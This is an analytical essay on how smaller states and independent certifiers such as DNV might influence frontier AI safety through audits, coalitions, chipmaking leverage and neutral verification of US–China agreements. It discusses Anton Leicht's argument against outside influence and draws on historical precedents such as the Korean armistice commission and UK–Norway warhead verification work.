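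This method suits a self-steering ferry because an assessor can list the harbours, weather and other ships it will meet. Nobody can write such a list for a frontier model, because millions of people use it for whatever they like. Some of its most dangerous abilities may also be unintended by its developer. DNV audits AI suppliers through interviews and documents, according to its *AI vendor capability assessment*, and such an audit would be unlikely to reveal those abilities.

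DNV's own projects are mostly in industry. In March 2026 it brought Norwegian companies together to plan a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting for testing high-risk industrial AI. The uses they discussed included autonomous navigation, fraud detection and predictive maintenance (DNV, 2026).

DNV has become involved in frontier AI mainly as an investor. It put $2.5 million into a San Francisco fund that has invested in Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. The fund gives DNV contacts and early knowledge of the field, but probably little say over what Apollo tests. OpenAI also took part in the San Francisco launch of DNV's paper, according to DNV's *Shaping the future of AI assurance* (2026), but this does not commit OpenAI to an audit.

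DNV could still reach developers through its industrial clients. *Middle power AI agency* (2026), a report from the American think tank Brookings, argues that smaller economies should concentrate on uses such as hospitals, power grids and ports, where buyers may care more about security and legal control than about price. An operator that needed DNV's approval for a grid controller could require the developer of the underlying model to supply test results, and the developer would have a commercial reason to comply. But tests of how a model controls a power grid would reveal little about whether it could help someone build a biological weapon.

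### Leicht's case against outside influence

Anton Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, argued in January 2026 that smaller states should stop trying to influence how American and Chinese companies develop AI. He called the idea that they could "untenable in the world as it is today". His "middle powers" include Europe's larger countries, but the argument applies at least as strongly to Norway or Singapore. It has five main premises:

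1. Conditions for selling a model abroad are in effect rules about how to develop it, because developers can't build a wholly separate model for each market.
2. If foreign rules become burdensome, developers can enlist the US government against them, and foreign governments will struggle to enforce them.
3. This resistance will grow, because AI and foreign technology rules now attract the attention of political leaders.
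4. Attempts to impose such rules harm the safety cause, both in the United States and in the countries that make them.
5. Safety advocates have limited people, money and credibility, which would achieve more on other problems in smaller states.

The first premise is strongest for training, because training one model for Norway and another for everyone else would be very expensive. It is weaker for filters, permissions and monitoring, which can differ by country. Tesla could accept tighter limits on its European driving software without changing its American cars. A certifier that asked for a better filter in Norway would meet less resistance than one that asked for different training, but it would protect fewer people.

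Canada's repeal of its digital services tax and Britain's loss of early access to models both support the second premise. The export directive of June 2026, issued after Leicht wrote, showed how quickly Washington could cut off foreign users. The European Union is the main counterexample. Leicht considers the safety chapter of its code of practice effective, but doubts that it adds much to California's SB 53 or that Europe would enforce it against determined American opposition. A large, contested fine for a frontier developer would test his prediction.

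Leicht points to the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, for the third premise. He thinks that foreign rules spread best when technical officials can settle them before politicians notice, and that each later attempt meets opposition sooner. If he is right, a certifier will have more influence through a useful testing tool, such as AISI's Inspect, than through a public campaign.

The fourth premise rests mainly on Leicht's reading of politics. He reports that American safety advocates now have to defend themselves against charges of importing European rules, and that campaigners in smaller states look as if they put a global mission ahead of their own country. Events since January suggest that Americans object more to foreign control than to audits. The Illinois House passed its audit requirement with no votes against. A Norwegian firm that did one of those audits would be applying American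 law, so opponents would find it harder to accuse the firm of exporting Norwegian rules.

Leicht would rather have advocates work on defences against AI-enabled crime and terrorism, on the economic effects of AI, and on preventing conflicts that unequal access to AI could cause. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) similarly urge middle powers to compete on adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. DNV's industrial work fits this advice well, so it is not evidence against Leicht's argument.

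The trade-off in the fifth premise is less severe for a certifier that funds its own work. An embedded team like METR's at Anthropic might cost $2.4 million a year, which would hardly affect a national cyber defence budget. The team's few specialists would be harder to spare, since they could be protecting hospitals and power stations at home.

Leicht also leaves "a potential door back". If middle powers pursued their own interests and became stronger, they might influence AI development after all.

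### Canada, chips and the price of a threat

Some people think smaller states could gain enough bargaining power by acting together. In June 2026, policy experts met at the British High Commission in Ottawa to discuss an AI safety report overseen by the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that participants proposed a new authority over AI companies, separate from the United States and China and perhaps led by Canada. One policy adviser doubted that Canada had the means yet, saying "nothing would happen" if Prime Minister Mark Carney called for a pause in AI development.

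Another participant said that some staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers wanted middle powers to "step up to the plate" because they did not trust the American government to act in good faith. This is second-hand evidence from anonymous people, and the employees may not speak for their companies. That same week, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a coalition led by the United States, and Carney reportedly agreed that the United States could lead one.

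A coalition also has to survive American pressure on its members. Suppose six states each require the same certificate for government purchases, and each has an independent 85% chance of resisting pressure to drop it. The chance that all six hold out is only about 38%, but the chance that at least four do is about 95%. The agreement should therefore be designed to stay in force if two members leave. In practice, one departure would make the next more likely, so 95% is too optimistic.

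Chipmaking equipment looks like a stronger source of bargaining power. The think tank Chatham House describes the Dutch company ASML as the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines used to print the most advanced chips. Foreign auditors have less leverage because American developers can easily hire American ones. The Dutch government could in theory block exports of the machines until American developers accepted a Dutch certificate.

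Such a threat would be out of proportion to its purpose. ASML's sales exceed €30 billion a year, so halting them for a month would cost the company more than €2.5 billion in sales, hundreds of times the price of a thorough audit. The United States could also retaliate. Brookings expects that even a cautious alliance of middle powers might face American restrictions on AI chips and cloud services, and notes that US export rules already cover some equipment made abroad with American technology. It advises against using supply chains to apply pressure.

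Forethought, a research organisation, argues that middle powers should take a harder line. Under its plan, they would build data centres, invest in AI companies and support the United States against China in return for guaranteed access to frontier AI. If the United States refused, they should be willing to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. Forethought concedes that the plan is far outside mainstream politics. The plan's main aim is access to AI, and a government that used its bargaining power to get access would have less left to demand safety examinations.

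Smaller demands would be easier to combine with access. A state that hosted a data centre could write into the contract that its certifier may examine how the developer protects models stored there. The developer could accept this more readily than a condition on how it trained those models, because the examination would affect only one site. As with government purchases, the state would have to insist on the term before it signed.

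Smaller states could also try to build a frontier model together. In an interview with Reed (2026), Leicht estimated that this would cost about $500 billion over four years and require some three million advanced chips, which the United States could withhold. He thought such a project probably wouldn't happen. The blogger guywj, in *The Future’s Not Set*, admires a related essay by Leicht but worries that it could be used to justify doing nothing. Certification is far cheaper, since one year of that spending would pay for 25,000 audits at $5 million each, but getting developers to act on the results is harder than funding the audits.

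### Developers that invite the certifier in

Leicht objects to foreign governments that impose conditions on American companies. Irregular imposed none, and it got its first clients without Israel having to threaten anyone. Developers found the help it offered useful, and OpenAI and Anthropic kept working with it after the incidents of summer 2026. Washington has less reason to resent a contractor that American companies chose themselves.

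But a certifier that depends on an invitation can obtain only the changes the developer is willing to make. OpenAI has reason to learn how well a model can hack, because customers and governments would blame it for an attack that used the model. It has much less reason to invite someone who might delay a profitable release. To insist on a delay, the certifier would need the backing of a government, insurer or large customer. If a foreign government provided that backing, Leicht's objection would apply again.

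The objection would not apply if the demand for certification came from within the United States. If Illinois requires an audit and a developer hires a Norwegian firm to do it, no foreign state is constraining an American company. The same is true if an American insurer or bank insists on the firm's certificate. Norway's bargaining power would then be irrelevant, and the firm would have to win the work on quality or price. Like other auditors chosen by their clients, it would also be tempted to please the client.

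An invitation does not protect a foreign examiner from the US government, as AISI discovered in September. As written, the June directive would also have excluded Irregular's Israeli staff, no matter how much Anthropic wanted their help.

### A verifier for Washington and Beijing

Neutrality would be most valuable if the United States and China agreed to limit, say, the size of training runs, but neither would let the other's inspectors into its data centres. They would then need a verifier that both accepted.

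Several obvious candidates look less neutral to Beijing. Norway and the Netherlands belong to NATO, and the Dutch government has restricted exports of ASML's machines to China. Many other states have joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains whose 24 signatories include Japan, South Korea and the European Union.

Washington may also make it harder for smaller states to stay on good terms with both the US and China. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August 2026, in which the department would tell partner governments that they can't combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target appears to be a Chinese-led AI organisation with 29 founding members. Kazakhstan has joined both that organisation and Pax Silica. Reuters could not establish whether the department would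 send the letter, but a smaller state hoping to verify a treaty would have to consider how Washington and Beijing might view its other memberships.

A verifier that one side distrusts is less useful to that side. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 20% chance that the United States is breaking an agreement, and the verifier detects 80% of violations and never raises a false alarm. If Beijing trusts the verifier completely, a clean report lowers its estimate to about 5%. If it thinks there is a 40% chance that the verifier would conceal an American violation, the same report lowers the estimate only to about 12%. Beijing might then decide the agreement was too risky, even if the verifier was honest.

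The Korean War armistice of 1953 dealt with a similar problem without finding a country that both sides trusted. The American-led side nominated Sweden and Switzerland to a supervisory commission, and China and North Korea nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia. The commission's teams were supposed to check at ports and airfields that neither side was bringing in reinforcements. They often disagreed, and in 1956 the American-led command ended the inspections in the South.

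An AI agreement could copy the paired teams but let each half report alone, which would avoid some of the deadlock. China could then rely on the examiners it had nominated to report American violations, without having to believe that the others were neutral. The United States would still have to admit examiners chosen by China, though it might accept Singaporeans or Brazilians more readily than Chinese officials.

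Neutrality also matters less if the verifier has little room for judgement. From 2007, Norway and Britain studied how inspectors could confirm that a country had dismantled a nuclear warhead without learning how to build one. The two countries developed equipment that measured radiation but showed inspectors only whether the object had passed the test. Norway has no nuclear weapons, yet its scientists helped develop and rehearse the method before any treaty required it.

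A smaller state could do similar work on equipment that confirms whether a data centre has exceeded an agreed limit and reveals nothing else. It could test the equipment on its own computers without needing anyone's permission. American and Chinese engineers would both need to inspect the design and choose at random which units to install and which to take apart. If they were satisfied, the designers' nationality would matter much less, and the smaller state's main contribution would be expertise.

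Someone would still have to investigate suspicious readings and interview staff, and the verifier's reputation would still matter for that work. Beijing would find it hard to accept a company like Irregular, which has American investors and clients. A certifier that wanted this role might have to turn down American money years in advance, without knowing whether there would ever be a treaty to verify.
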